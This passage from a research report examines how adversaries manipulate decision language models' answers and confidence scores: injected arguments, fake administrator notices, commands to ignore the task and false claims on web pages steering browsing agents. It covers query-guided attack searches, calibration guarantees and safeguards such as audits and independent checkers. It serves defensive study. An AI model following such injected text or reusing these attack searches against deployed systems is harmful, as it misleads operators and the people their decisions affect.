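Even where Jev is calibrated on average, its probabilities for a single case may contradict each other. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked it whether a label applied to a text and, in a separate request, whether the label did not apply. The two probabilities should add up to 100%, but their sum was off by an average of 6.4 points and was usually too high. When exactly one of three labels had to be true and the researchers asked about each separately, the probabilities added up to 114% on average. On the first test, the open language model Qwen3.8-27B was off by 29 points when the researchers used its token probabilities and by 12 when they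 used its stated ones. Jev is more consistent than Qwen, but the wording of the developer's question may still decide whether a case near the threshold passes.

### Arguing Jev out of a correct answer

Someone who sends a support ticket or an insurance claim writes part of the material that the model judges. Hu and colleagues tested what such a person could do, using a benchmark of 862 questions from 71 situations, including customer support and content moderation. The attacker cannot see Jev's internals but can send it requests and read the probabilities. Nine of the 12 attack methods edit only the material, and the other three change the list of options.

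In one example, a customer asks how many disposable virtual cards they can make per day, and Jev has to choose what a direct answer must contain: a limit, a balance, a location or a refund. It correctly chose "limit" with a rescaled confidence of 1.00. The attack added an argument that the number of cards depends on the customer's balance, so the answer must be the account balance. Jev then chose "balance" with a rescaled confidence of at least 0.96.

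For most methods, the language model DeepSeek Flash wrote the edits. It proposed up to 24 at a time, and a program sent each one to Jev and measured how close it came to changing the answer. For a Choice question, this measure was the probability of the leading wrong option minus that of the correct one. DeepSeek Flash then used the results to propose more edits. Like the attacks guided by a model's stated confidence, this search used the probabilities as feedback.

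On a sample of 465 combinations of question and method, a single proposal changed 13.1% of Jev's correct decisions, while the full search, with its feedback and extra attempts, changed 43.2%. Successful attacks that used arguments or commands needed a median of 24 queries, which would cost about 0.04 cents at the price Brom reports, 1.6 cents per 1,000 decisions. The attacker can run these queries through their own account, where the operator won't see them, but has to know or guess how the operator worded the question.

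An edit that adds a new fact may change which answer is correct. Hu and colleagues therefore had language models review the 7,802 edited questions, and kept the 5,586 whose correct answer was judged to be unchanged. They counted an attack as successful only if Jev had answered the original question correctly and got the edited one wrong in at least two of three tries. By that measure, the attacks changed 46.3% of Jev's correct decisions. When they repeated the original questions, only 0.17% of the answers were wrong, so random variation explains almost none of the effect.

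For most of the benchmark's questions (586 of 862), the answer key uses the answer Jev gave consistently over ten runs. People reviewed or settled the answers to 185 others, a program computed 50, and three language models agreed on the remaining 41. To audit the key, Hu and colleagues had three language models answer every question without seeing Jev's answers. The models' answers matched 584 of the 591 that had originally come from Jev, and the researchers corrected five of the other seven.

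This key probably overstates Jev's accuracy of 92.9% on the unedited questions, and the 0.17% figure would probably be higher with an independent key. The key affects the attack results less, because if Jev gave the same answer ten times and three other models agreed, an edit that changes that answer has probably made it wrong.

The review of the edited questions is a weaker point. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged 52 of them and agreed with only 65–75% of the reviewers' verdicts. Counting every edit the reviewers rejected as a failed attack lowers the success rate from 46.3% to 32.3%, but this doesn't remove invalid edits that the reviewers accepted.

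Earlier attacks on Jev had very different success rates. In one experiment that Tang and Zheng review, text written to mislead Jev without changing the correct answer redirected 61.4% of its correct decisions, compared with 2.2% for neutral text. In another, injected commands succeeded only 3.5% of the time, even when the attacker used Jev's scores to refine the commands. The rates evidently depend on the tasks, the search and the definition of success.

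Training for calibration does not seem to protect a model from these attacks. Hu and colleagues sent the attack text they had found for Jev to eight open decision models, and it changed 34.0–51.7% of their correct decisions. They also compared two versions of a small open model that differed only in a round of reinforcement learning for calibration. On the questions usable for both versions, the attacks changed 45.7% of each version's correct decisions.

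### What gets through the gate

These are all answer-changing attacks, and the damage comes from confidence that stays high after the answer has become wrong.

A decision model's confidence comes from the probability of its most probable option. Suppose Jev gives the right option 95% and the wrong one 5%, and an attacker's text gradually shifts probability to the wrong option. Confidence falls from 95% to 50%, where the two options tie, and then rises again as the wrong option pulls ahead. If the text is only just persuasive enough to change the answer, confidence is low and the gate stops the answer. If the text is more persuasive, confidence returns to 95%, but for the wrong option.

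Hu and colleagues tested a gate that accepted answers with a rescaled confidence of at least 0.8. They used only Choice and Score questions that Jev had answered correctly and with enough confidence to pass before the attack. When they repeated these questions without edits, 99.4% of the answers passed, and none of those was wrong. Under attack, coverage fell to 58.7% and selective risk rose to 23.5%, so

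0.587 × 0.235 = 13.8%

of attacked requests ended in a wrong automatic action. The other 41.3% of requests went to a person, which is useful to an attacker who wants to overload the reviewers. With a threshold of 0.99, coverage was 37.7% and selective risk 7.9%. Wrong automatic actions fell to 3.0% of attacked requests, but 62.3% needed a person.

These averages cover all 12 methods, and an attacker would choose one that works:

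| Attack | Correct decisions changed | Coverage at 0.8 | Selective risk at 0.8 | Wrong automatic actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrased sentence | 8.0% | 85.8% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Changed characters | 24.1% | 72.7% | 10.0% | 7.3% |
| Someone else's opinion | 57.5% | 37.2% | 41.0% | 15.3% |
| Irrelevant background | 67.4% | 41.5% | 56.3% | 23.4% |
| Flawed argument | 77.2% | 33.3% | 81.6% | 27.2% |
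| Fake administrator's notice | 86.1% | 32.1% | 95.7% | 30.7% |
| Command to ignore the task | 92.0% | 42.1% | 98.1% | 41.3% |

The last column is coverage times selective risk. A filter that looks for commands might catch the last two attacks, but the flawed argument can work without commands. When Hu and colleagues left out the few arguments that contained command-like phrases, the success rate was still 77.6%.

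An attacker trying to beat the gate could probably do better than the results in the table. On Choice questions, the search stopped once the wrong option led the correct one by 10 percentage points. With two options, that could be 55% against 45%, a rescaled confidence of only 0.1. An attacker could keep searching until the wrong answer passed the threshold.

### False claims on a web page

Some programs use decision models to operate a web browser. The model reads the page and chooses what to click, and the program clicks it. Li and colleagues built 1,440 artificial tasks of this kind, each with a few numbers on the page, a comment from an outsider, and two to four buttons. The tasks covered six kinds of calculation at eight levels of difficulty.

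The researchers changed only the comment. In one task, the model has to click "True" if A is greater than B, and the page shows that A is 2 and B is 3. One version of the comment falsely says that someone has verified the conclusion that A is greater than B. Another misstates the evidence by saying that A stands for −2 and B for −3. Each table cell gives accuracy, average confidence and ECE, in that order. Confidence here is the highest probability, without Jev's rescaling.

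| Model | Ordinary page | False conclusion | False evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 94.8% / 93.0% / 2.2 | 36.8% / 83.4% / 47.2 | 36.6% / 76.0% / 41.1 |
| Jev 1.14 | 96.5% / 95.4% / 1.7 | 80.5% / 86.5% / 6.9 | 27.2% / 79.9% / 52.8 |
| Luna Decisions | 79.0% / 76.6% / 3.4 | 33.8% / 79.4% / 45.7 | 45.0% / 54.8% / 11.8 |
| Microsoft Decision-1 | 93.6% / 90.4% / 3.3 | 43.0% / 89.3% / 46.9 | 40.4% / 79.0% / 38.6 |

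The four models' average expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 2.6 points on ordinary pages to 36.7 on pages with a false conclusion and 36.1 on pages with false evidence. A false conclusion reduced Jev 1.13's accuracy by 58 points but its confidence by less than 10. Luna Decisions responded more safely to false evidence. Its confidence fell by 22 points, so a confidence gate would have stopped most of its new errors.

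False conclusions succeeded more often on harder tasks, and false evidence on easier ones. Li and colleagues suggest that a model adopts the supplied answer when the calculation is too hard to do in one step, but calculates correctly from the false numbers when it is easy. A company that tested a model with only one kind of claim could therefore miss many of its failures.

Jev 1.14 was much less vulnerable than Jev 1.13 to one attack but more vulnerable to another. With a false conclusion on the page, Jev 1.13 chose the attacker's button 62.5% of the time and Jev 1.14 only 18.9%. With false evidence, the rate rose from 60.7% to 70.6%. On ordinary pages, Jev 1.14 was slightly more accurate and slightly better calibrated. A company that tested only ordinary pages before upgrading would have seen this small improvement but missed the larger changes under attack. The study doesn't show what TypeSafe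 changed between the versions.

### Why a stricter threshold can let through a larger share of errors

An operator who learns of these attacks may want to raise the threshold. The table shows how many of Jev 1.13's 1,440 answers passed at two thresholds, and how many of those were wrong:

| Page | Passed at 80% | Wrong | Passed at 95% | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,251 | 9 (0.7%) | 1,091 | 2 (0.2%) |
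| False conclusion | 924 | 696 (75.3%) | 484 | 464 (95.9%) |
| False evidence | 700 | 586 (83.7%) | 350 | 317 (90.6%) |

A higher confidence threshold lowers selective risk only if it removes a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones. On ordinary pages, raising the threshold from 80% to 95% removed 78% of the wrong answers and 12% of the right ones. When the page contained a false conclusion, the same increase removed 33% of the wrong answers (232 of 696) and 91% of the right ones (208 of 228).

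The false claim had reversed the relation between confidence and accuracy. Even when a model still chose the right button, the claim usually lowered its confidence. Among tasks that the models had answered correctly on ordinary pages, the probability of the right button fell in 87–99% of cases, depending on the model and the claim. The remaining right answers were therefore often below 95% confidence, while many of the answers above 95% were ones the claim had changed.

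The stricter gate still reduced wrong clicks from 696 to 464 by sending most answers to a person. Almost all of the few answers that passed were wrong.

In the tests by Hu and colleagues, by contrast, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.99 lowered selective risk. Many of their edits were weak and probably left Jev right and nearly certain, so many correct answers still passed the higher threshold. The 0.99 result also covers a different group of questions, only those on which Jev's rescaled confidence was at least 0.99 before the attack. An operator can't tell from ordinary inputs which of these patterns a real attack would follow.

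### What brief reasoning gained and cost

Li and colleagues first tried to protect the models by changing their instructions. Told to ignore all outside information, Jev 1.13 chose the attacker's button on 10% of altered pages, down from 62%, but Luna Decisions still chose it on 42%, down from 53%. This instruction is also useless for tasks that depend on comments, such as summarising a discussion. A milder instruction, to weigh outside information cautiously against the page's records, made false conclusions less effective against all four models, but it made false evidence more effective against Microsoft Decision-1 and both versions of Jev.

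Decision models answer in a single step, without working through the problem in text. To see what that costs, the researchers compared Luna Decisions with GPT-6 Luna, a general model that OpenAI built on the same base. GPT-6 Luna can write out some reasoning before it answers, and a setting controls how much. They used 48 of the tasks, one for each combination of calculation and difficulty, which gave 96 altered pages. These are the results with the cautious instruction:

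| Model and reasoning | Accuracy, ordinary pages | Accuracy, altered pages | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna Decisions | 77.1% | 38.5% | 0.29 s |
| GPT-6 Luna, none | 87.5% | 68.8% | 1.19 s |
| GPT-6 Luna, low | 100% | 95.8% | 1.94 s |
| GPT-6 Luna, medium | 100% | 97.9% | 1.96 s |
| GPT-6 Luna, high | 100% | 99.0% | 1.87 s |

At the low setting, GPT-6 Luna wrote an average of 28 tokens of reasoning and was 57 points more accurate on altered pages than Luna Decisions. Switching to the general model without reasoning accounted for 30 of those points, and reasoning added about 27. The switch also added 0.9 seconds, and reasoning another 0.75. Without the cautious instruction, GPT-6 Luna at the low setting was 83.3% accurate on altered pages.

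The difference between 0.3 and 1.9 seconds would matter to a program that clicks through a long series of pages, but not to an insurer paying a claim. The tasks may exaggerate the benefit, because they were all calculations with one right answer, and writing out the steps helps a model with arithmetic even when nobody is attacking it. It is unknown whether 28 tokens would help it reject a bad argument about an insurance claim. The general model also returned only a choice of button, so an operator who wanted a confidence score would have to get it another way.

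Hu and colleagues found no such benefit when they compared two versions of an open decision model, one of which could reason before answering. Attacks changed 42.0% of the correct decisions made by the version that could reason and 39.4% of those made by the other. The two versions also differed in their training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning. The first version reasoned only when its highest probability was below 60%, so an attack that immediately made it confident in a wrong answer would also stop it from reasoning. Cascades have the same weakness.

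### When it pays to act on the score

Suppose it costs an operator 10 to have a person review an answer and 50 to act on a wrong one. If an answer has a probability p of being correct, acting on it costs an average of (1 − p) × 50. This is less than 10 when p is above

1 − 10/50 = 80%

Brom proves that the general rule, which sets the threshold at 1 − review cost / error cost, gives the lowest expected cost of any rule that uses only the score, provided that the score is calibrated. The rule worked well for Jev on the Portuguese requests. When an error costs ten times as much as a review, the rule sets the threshold at 90%, and the gate cost about a quarter as much as reviewing everything. An operator who uses Jev's rescaled confidence has to convert the threshold first. A probability of 80% corresponds to a rescaled confidence of 0.6 for two options and 0.73 for four.

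Under attack, the score no longer gives the probability that the answer is correct. In the tests of Jev with a threshold of 0.8, 23.5% of the attacked answers that passed the gate were wrong. At that rate, accepting an attacked answer that passes costs an average of 0.235 × 50 = 11.75, slightly more than the 10 that reviewing it would cost.

Attackers can also choose which cases to attack. If they pick cases in which an error costs 500, each attacked answer that passes costs an average of 117.5. If all the other answers are correct, automation stops paying when the attacked share of passing answers reaches

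review cost / (selective risk × error cost) = 10 / (0.235 × 500) = 8.5%

Selective risk depends on the attack, so the break-even share does too:

| Attack | Selective risk | Break-even share, errors cost 50 | Break-even share, errors cost 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 methods | 23.5% | 85% | 8.5% |
| Flawed argument | 81.6% | 25% | 2.5% |
| Command to ignore the task | 98.1% | 20% | 2.0% |

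In practice, some of the other answers will be wrong. If 5% are, and each error costs 50, they already cost an average of 2.5 per answer. The break-even share for the average attack on expensive cases then falls from 8.5% to 6.5%.

An operator who knows the stakes in each case can set a higher threshold where an error would lose more. For an error that loses 500, the rule gives a threshold of 98%. With a threshold of 0.99 on Jev's rescaled confidence, selective risk under attack was 7.9%, so each attacked answer that passed would carry an expected loss of 39.5, and the break-even share would be about 25%. This is a clear improvement, but with a calibrated score the expected loss at that threshold would be at most 5.

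The operator can also cap the cost of a wrong answer. In a customer-support example in AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), Jev estimates only whether the customer is asking for a refund. Ordinary code then checks whether the customer is eligible and caps the refund. If the cap keeps the cost of an error at 50, the average attack has to reach 85% of passing answers before automation stops paying, but an attack that uses a flawed argument has to reach only 25%.

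An operator who tracks only accuracy could miss the point at which automation stops paying. If 8.5% of passing answers are attacked and 23.5% of those are wrong, only 2% of all passing answers are wrong, and the operator would see 98% accuracy. That is well above the 80% the original calculation required, but each error would cost ten times as much as that calculation assumed.

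## Guarantees and safeguards when an adversary picks the questions

To work out when automation is worthwhile, an operator has to estimate how many attacks there will be and how often they will succeed. A guarantee that held against every attacker would make these estimates unnecessary. Statisticians have proved several calibration guarantees, but each assumes limits on what the attacker can see, choose or change.

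### The forecasting game

Every morning, a forecaster announces the probability of rain. The forecaster is calibrated if, over a long period, it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and likewise at every other level. Suppose an opponent who controls the weather hears each forecast first and makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%.

| Forecast | Weather | How often it rains after this forecast | Gap |
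|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Rain | 100% | 90 points |
| 40% | Rain | 100% | 60 points |
| 50% | Dry | 0% | 50 points |
| 80% | Dry | 0% | 80 points |

*Approachability, Regret and Calibration; implications and equivalences* (2013) recounts that Oakes and Dawid published proofs in 1985 that no deterministic forecasting method can be calibrated against every sequence of outcomes. A deterministic method always gives the same forecast after the same history, so an opponent who knows the method can work out the forecast in advance. If that opponent controls the weather, they can keep the gap between the forecast probability and the observed frequency to at least 50 percentage points at every forecast level, however much the forecaster knows about the weather.

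In a question-answering system, the forecast event is "the answer is correct" instead of "it rains". Someone who sends in questions can't change which answers are correct, but may be able to get the same result by choosing which questions to submit. The attacker tries questions in a private account, reads the model's confidence, and submits only those it gets wrong with high confidence. If the model replies the same way every time, the attacker has in effect seen the forecast before choosing the outcome.

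Foster and Vohra avoided this problem in 1998 by letting the forecaster choose each forecast partly at random. The opponent may know the method and the whole history, but must decide the weather before the forecaster makes the random draw.

One simple procedure of this kind uses only the forecasts 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. For each level, the forecaster keeps a tally of how many more rainy days there have been than the forecasts implied. Suppose the tally is +3 at 40%, where it has rained too often, and −3 at 50%, where it has rained too rarely. The forecaster tosses a coin to choose between those two levels:

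| | Coin picks 40% | Coin picks 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | +3 becomes +3.6 (worse by 0.6) | −3 becomes −2.5 (better by 0.5) |
| Dry | +3 becomes +2.6 (better by 0.4) | −3 becomes −3.5 (worse by 0.5) |

For each forecast level, the forecaster keeps a tally of how far it has rained too often or too rarely. It can't rain too rarely after a forecast of 0% or too often after a forecast of 100%, so unless some level is already on target, there must be two neighbouring levels where the tallies switch from too often to too rarely. The forecaster tosses a coin to choose between these two levels, adjusting the odds if their tallies differ in size. Whatever weather the opponent picks, the tallies then get worse by only 0.05 on average, and a finer set of levels makes that amount smaller.

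Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, prove that in general the error of such methods shrinks no faster than one over the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes at least four times as many rounds. If the opponent also sees the random draw, the error need not shrink at all. They also study a version of the game without random draws, in which the forecaster may announce a narrow range, such as 49% to 51%, and the judge uses whichever end is closer to the outcome. The error then shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of rounds. The opponent's rule worked only because it treated 49.9% and 50.1% differently, a difference an insurer would hardly care about.

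### What the game requires of an operator

The randomising forecaster has to see the outcome of every round, which *Approachability, Regret and Calibration* calls a crucial assumption. An insurer that pays every claim above a threshold without investigating never learns which payments were mistakes, so it can't keep the tallies the forecaster needs. The forecaster also has to keep changing the scores as results come in, whereas the models in the earlier experiments had fixed parameters.

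The random draw has to come after the question is final, and there can be only one draw per question. An attacker who can submit the same claim ten times and get a fresh score each time has ten chances to pass the gate. The guarantee also covers only the long run. It allows large errors in the early rounds, when a single false claim might cost the insurer more than the gate saves in a month.

Even when all these conditions hold, the scores may be useless. *Approachability, Regret and Calibration* notes that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can use such a method to pass for an expert. Suppose a system gets 900 of 1,000 honest questions right and all 1,000 of an attacker's questions wrong. If it can't tell the two groups apart, the only calibrated score it can give every question is 45%. A gate with an 80% threshold then stops all 2,000 answers. The attacker gets no wrong answer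 accepted but forces the operator to review everything.

### Calibration within many groups at once

An operator would prefer confidence scores that stay informative and are calibrated on any group of questions an attacker might pick. *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (2020) shows that, with finite data, no test can reliably verify that a deterministic forecaster is calibrated on every such group. The developer therefore has to decide in advance which groups to protect.

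Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced multicalibration, which requires calibration within every group in a chosen collection. They wanted to stop algorithms from treating people unfairly, for instance by giving everyone in a poor community the same low credit score and so overlooking those who would repay. For a group S and a score v, the condition is

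| v − average true probability among members of S with score v | ≤ α

Here α is the tolerance. The condition must hold at every score, but the developer may leave out a share α of each group. With α = 0.05, the scores must be within five points of the truth for at least 95% of every group. The groups may overlap, so a question can belong to "tax", "foreign income" and "mentions a pension" at the same time. A program must be able to recognise each group from the input, for example by a combination of four attributes.

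The method starts with any set of scores and repeats two steps. It finds a group and a score level at which the average score is too far from the truth, then shifts those members' scores to close the gap. If foreign income were one of the groups, this would lower the tax helpline's score on that topic from 90% to 45%. Each correction also reduces the squared error, so the process has to stop. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) gives a version that stops after fewer than 4/α² rounds.

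Protecting more groups takes surprisingly little extra data. The bound that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove on the number of labelled examples grows with

log(number of groups) / (α^5.5 · γ^1.5)

where γ is the smallest group's share of the population. Going from a thousand groups to a million only doubles this figure. Halving the smallest share multiplies it by 2.8, and halving the tolerance multiplies it by 45. Computing time is a bigger obstacle, because the general method has to search through all the groups, and the researchers show that under standard cryptographic assumptions no algorithm can avoid a cost that grows steeply with their number.

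### Why rare groups get less protection

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues apply the same tolerance inside every group, but only to groups above the minimum share γ. Other versions limit how much each group may add to the error of the whole population, which protects rare groups much less. A group adds its share of the questions multiplied by its gap. If it may add at most 0.01, then a group that makes up 5% of the questions can have a gap of

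0.01 / 0.05 = 0.2

or 20 points. The definition that Detommaso and colleagues use is looser still, because it puts the limit on the squared gap. With the same numbers, the average squared gap can be up to 0.2, so the typical gap can be √0.2, or about 45 points.

| Group's share of the questions | Largest gap if the group may add 0.01 to the average gap | Largest typical gap if the limit of 0.01 applies to squared gaps |
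|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 points | 14 points |
| 20% | 5 points | 22 points |
| 5% | 20 points | 45 points |
| 1% | 100 points | 100 points |

Either limit allows a gap of any size for a group that makes up 1% of the questions. An attacker who asks only questions from that group encounters the full gap every time, even though it has little effect on the average.

Prompts don't come with ready-made attributes such as age or income, so Detommaso and colleagues group them either by clustering their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) or by asking a language model yes-or-no questions about each prompt. They report that, on several sets of questions, the resulting scores were substantially better calibrated within groups than those of existing methods. They did not set out to resist an adversary, who could exploit either way of forming groups. If an attacker can reword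 a question about foreign income so that the language model classifies it as a question about wages, the system will apply the wrong correction.

### What carries over to a new mix of questions

An attacker who picks the questions changes the mix a model receives. Pollsters face the same problem when a sample contains too few old people, and they correct for it by giving each old person's answer more weight. To choose the weights, they need to know the make-up of the population. An operator doesn't know beforehand which questions an attacker will favour, so can't choose the weights in advance.

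Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022) connected this problem to multicalibration in *Universal adaptability*. According to the summary in *HappyMap* (2023), a predictor that is multicalibrated for a suitable class of weights estimates the average outcome in a new population about as well as the best reweighting in that class. The developer can fit the predictor without any data from the new population.

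For confidence scores, the reason lies in the earlier formula for the gap on a chosen mix. Question by question, with the attacker's weight w(x), the confidence f(x) and the outcome y (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one), it becomes

gap on the new mix = average over the ordinary mix of w(x) · (f(x) − y)

Fitting the scores for a class of weights means making this average small for every w in the class. If the attacker's w is in the class, average confidence stays close to accuracy on the attacker's mix. If the class contains only an approximation to w, the gap can grow by at most the average distance between w and that approximation. The 20-point gap for rare groups follows from the same formula. An attacker who asks only about a group that makes up 5% of the questions gives that group a weight of 20, and 20 × 0.01 = 0.2.

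*Multi-CATE* (2024) describes the result as a guarantee about the average outcome under a broad class of unknown shifts. Average confidence could therefore match accuracy on the new mix while the highest scores are still too high, which would matter for a gate. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) extends the result with a theorem that multicalibration itself carries over to the new mix.

These theorems don't cover an attacker who knows which individual answers are wrong. To include that attacker's weights in the class, the developer would have to know the errors too.

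Like the reweighting of the helpline's questions, they also require that no new kinds of question appear and that accuracy on the old kinds doesn't change. The second condition fails if the law changes, or if hidden circumstances differ between honest and dishonest claimants who submit identical forms. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) extends multicalibration to such cases by defining groups on inputs and outcomes together. The class must then contain every reweighting of inputs and outcomes that might occur, so the developer has to foresee how the relation between them could change. Edited inputs violate the first condition, because the ordinary sample contained nothing like a picture with a calculated pattern in it.

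### A worst case for small edits

*Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) bounds the damage that small edits to images can do. The guarantee requires that, for each image and every edit up to a given size, the classifier's answer stays the same and its confidence stays between a known lower limit l and a known upper limit u.

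Given these facts, the attacker's best move is obvious. To make the Brier score as bad as possible, the attacker pushes confidence down to l on every correct answer and up to u on every wrong one. With cₙ equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the theorem gives the worst possible score over N images as

certified Brier score = (1/N) Σₙ [ cₙ · (1 − lₙ)² + (1 − cₙ) · uₙ² ]

Take two predictions. The first is correct, with confidence between 0.7 and 0.95. The second is wrong, with confidence between 0.4 and 0.8. The worst case is

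(0.3² + 0.8²) / 2 = (0.09 + 0.64) / 2 = 0.365

If the confidence scores were 0.9 and 0.5 before the attack, the Brier score was 0.13, so an attacker could nearly triple it but raise it no further. Confidence scores at those limits would reach this bound exactly.

Emde and colleagues obtain the limits through randomised smoothing. The system adds random noise to many copies of an image, 100,000 in their experiments, and reports the most common answer and the average confidence. Noisy copies of the original and of a slightly edited version look much alike, so a small edit can change the averages only by a limited amount.

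The expected calibration error (ECE) is harder to bound, because an attacker can also move answers between bins. Suppose an evaluator uses two bins, split at 50%, and the model gives one correct answer and one wrong one. The worst confidence scores for the Brier score are 70% for the correct answer and 80% for the wrong one, which puts both in the upper bin. Average confidence is then 75% and accuracy is 50%, so the ECE is 25 points. If the attacker lowers the wrong answer's confidence to just under 50%, each answer has its own bin, and the ECE rises to about (30 + 50)/2 = 40 points. Emde and colleagues search for the worst arrangement with an optimisation program. The program may miss it, so they call the result approximate, and it doesn't guarantee a limit on the ECE.

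The table gives their results for the CIFAR-10 photographs. They measure an edit by its total size over all 3,072 values in a photograph. The second column converts this to steps on the usual 255-step scale, assuming the attacker spreads the edit evenly. The last two columns compare ordinary adversarial training with further training on images edited to damage calibration.

| Size of edit | Steps per value | Share of images with a provably correct answer | Worst ECE found, ordinary training | Worst ECE found, calibration training |
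|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 83–86% | 10.9 points | 10.0 points |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 74–78% | 27.8 points | 27.1 points |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 56–59% | 49.3 points | 41.3 points |
| 1.0 | 4.6 | 35–38% | 56.4 points | 47.1 points |

The special training helps with larger edits, but a worst case of 47 points would do little to reassure an operator. The calibration figures also exclude images where an edit of that size might change the answer.

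These certificates apply to image classifiers. A similar certificate for text would need to measure edit size in a way that counts a false sentence in an insurance claim as large, and the attacks on decision models used whole arguments. The theorem also doesn't restrict which images the attacker submits. In the worked example, the worst-case score would be 0.64 if the attacker submitted only the second image. An attacker could bring the score close to 1 without editing anything by submitting only images that the classifier gets wrong with near certainty.

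### Safeguards and the powers they address

An operator who can't get a guarantee can still make attacks harder or less profitable. The table compares five common safeguards by what the attacker can do. Its entries are based partly on the experiments described earlier and partly on the calculations after the table.

| Safeguard | Attacker chooses the questions | Attacker edits the input | Attacker has altered the model |
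|---|---|---|---|
| Random audits of confident answers | Find errors after the fact | Find errors after the fact | Find errors only if the sample includes the trigger |
| Agreement among samples | Catches guesses, misses repeated errors | Weak against persuasive text | Little evidence |
| Limits on repeated queries | Slow the search | Slow trial and error, but not edits calculated elsewhere | No effect |
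| Independent checks | Work if the checker makes different errors | Work if the attacker can't test against the checker | Work if the checker has a different origin |
| Separating trusted from untrusted text | No effect | Protects instructions and records, not the attacker's own evidence | Little effect |

Random audits are the most general of these safeguards, because an auditor who establishes the truth will notice a wrong answer whatever caused it. They work less well when the attacks are few and valuable. Suppose an insurer pays 100,000 claims automatically and one attacker filed ten of them. If the insurer audits 1% of payments, it has about a 10% chance of catching at least one of the ten. The chance rises to about 40% if it audits 5% of payments, and 89% if it audits 20%.

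Audits can also deter false claims. If a false claim brings in 500 and the insurer audits 5% of payments, the attacker gains an average of 0.95 × 500 = 475 per claim, minus 5% of the penalty for getting caught. False claims therefore become unprofitable on average once the penalty exceeds 9,500. This wouldn't deter someone who has only an anonymous account to lose. At 10 per review, auditing 5% of payments costs an average of 0.50 per payment, and the insurer can audit large payments more often. The selection has to be random, like the forecaster's coin toss, because an attacker who can predict which claims the insurer will audit will submit different ones.

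Emde and colleagues point out that operators who monitor calibration may withdraw a model after a bad audit, so an attacker who wants the service offline can target the calibration figures. An operator who records the topic and source of each audited answer can instead suspend automation for one kind of question and keep the rest running.

Requiring samples to agree helps mainly against an adversary who selects the questions. In the audit of Apple's model, it removed most of the wrong answers and nearly half of the right ones. It helps much less when an attacker has persuaded the model, since the attacks that Hu and colleagues counted as successes against Jev produced a wrong answer in most of the repeated tries.

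Query limits have to be very strict to matter. NIST's catalogue of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), reports that recent black-box methods can typically fool a classifier with fewer than 1,000 queries, and successful arguments against Jev usually took far fewer. A limit of 1,000 a day would stop neither. Operators can do better by counting attempts per claim instead of per account, so that a claimant who rewords the same claim five times gets a human reviewer. Even this doesn't stop someone who practises on a private copy of the model or through the vendor's own service, or someone who computes an attack once and reuses it, like the picture border that made cascades defer.

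Adding a checker multiplies the error rates only if the checker's errors are independent of the model's. If a model is wrong on 5% of answers and a checker misses a fifth of those errors, 1% get through. If the checker tends to miss the same errors the model makes, nearly all 5% may. Models of the same family can share many errors, so a checker from another developer is the better choice. The attacker must not be able to query the checker, because access to the checker's score was enough to make it useless in tests by Khanmohammadi and colleagues. Letting a general model reason briefly before it answers may help on some tasks. The strongest check uses evidence that the attacker didn't supply, which for a storm damage claim could be the weather record for the address.

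Separating trusted from untrusted text relies on the same idea. Telling a model which text to distrust is a weak form of separation, because the model still reads all of it. Li and colleagues tried an instruction to ignore outside information, and it protected one decision model far better than another. It is safer to keep untrusted text away from decisions that don't need it. A program can take the policy limit and payment history from the insurer's own database, and show the model the claimant's account only for questions about what the claimant says happened. The claimant can still lie in that account, so someone or something has to compare it with the facts.

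Most of these safeguards do little about an altered model. An operator can compare the model file's digital fingerprint with the one its developer published. This would expose tampering after publication, but not tampering by the developer. Proofs of calibration protect against a dishonest provider, but only within the limits of the reference set. A check from an independent source covers both cases, because two unrelated models are unlikely to contain the same backdoor.

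### What official guidance covers

NIST's index of attacks has no entry for attacks on confidence. It sorts attacks on classifiers mainly by whether they disrupt a service, make it misperform or reveal private information. Vassilev and colleagues define evasion, one of the attacks that make a model misperform, as changing an input so that the model's classification changes. This definition excludes calibration attacks, which leave the classification unchanged. Confidence scores appear in the index as information that helps attackers search for inputs that change the classification.

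The broader categories could include attacks on confidence. An integrity violation is any deliberate interference that makes a system perform worse against its objectives, so raising confidence in a wrong answer would qualify if the system acts on the score. Lowering confidence until reviewers can't keep up would count as an attack on availability. But no entry in the index would lead an operator to test for either attack.

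The catalogue does describe real attacks on a system with a confidence gate. A commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate real sites to steal passwords, sent pages to security analysts when it was uncertain. Researchers examined 4,600 of these uncertain pages and identified 100 that someone had altered to deceive the detector. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring, with no sign of the calculated edits common in the research literature. The gate worked on these 100 pages, but the sample can't show how many altered pages the detector had confidently passed as harmless, since those never reached an analyst.

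Vassilev and colleagues also warn that researchers have repeatedly published defences that later attacks broke. One team bypassed 13 of them by tailoring an attack to each one. An operator who tests a safeguard should therefore assume that the attacker knows about it.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that score people's credit, to be suitably accurate, robust and secure. Its list of threats includes poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components and inputs designed to make a model err. The article doesn't mention calibration or confidence scores, but it does cover attempts by outsiders to alter a system's outputs or performance, and a regulator could reasonably treat a confidence score as an output. Providers have to declare their system's accuracy, but a calibration attack leaves that figure unchanged.
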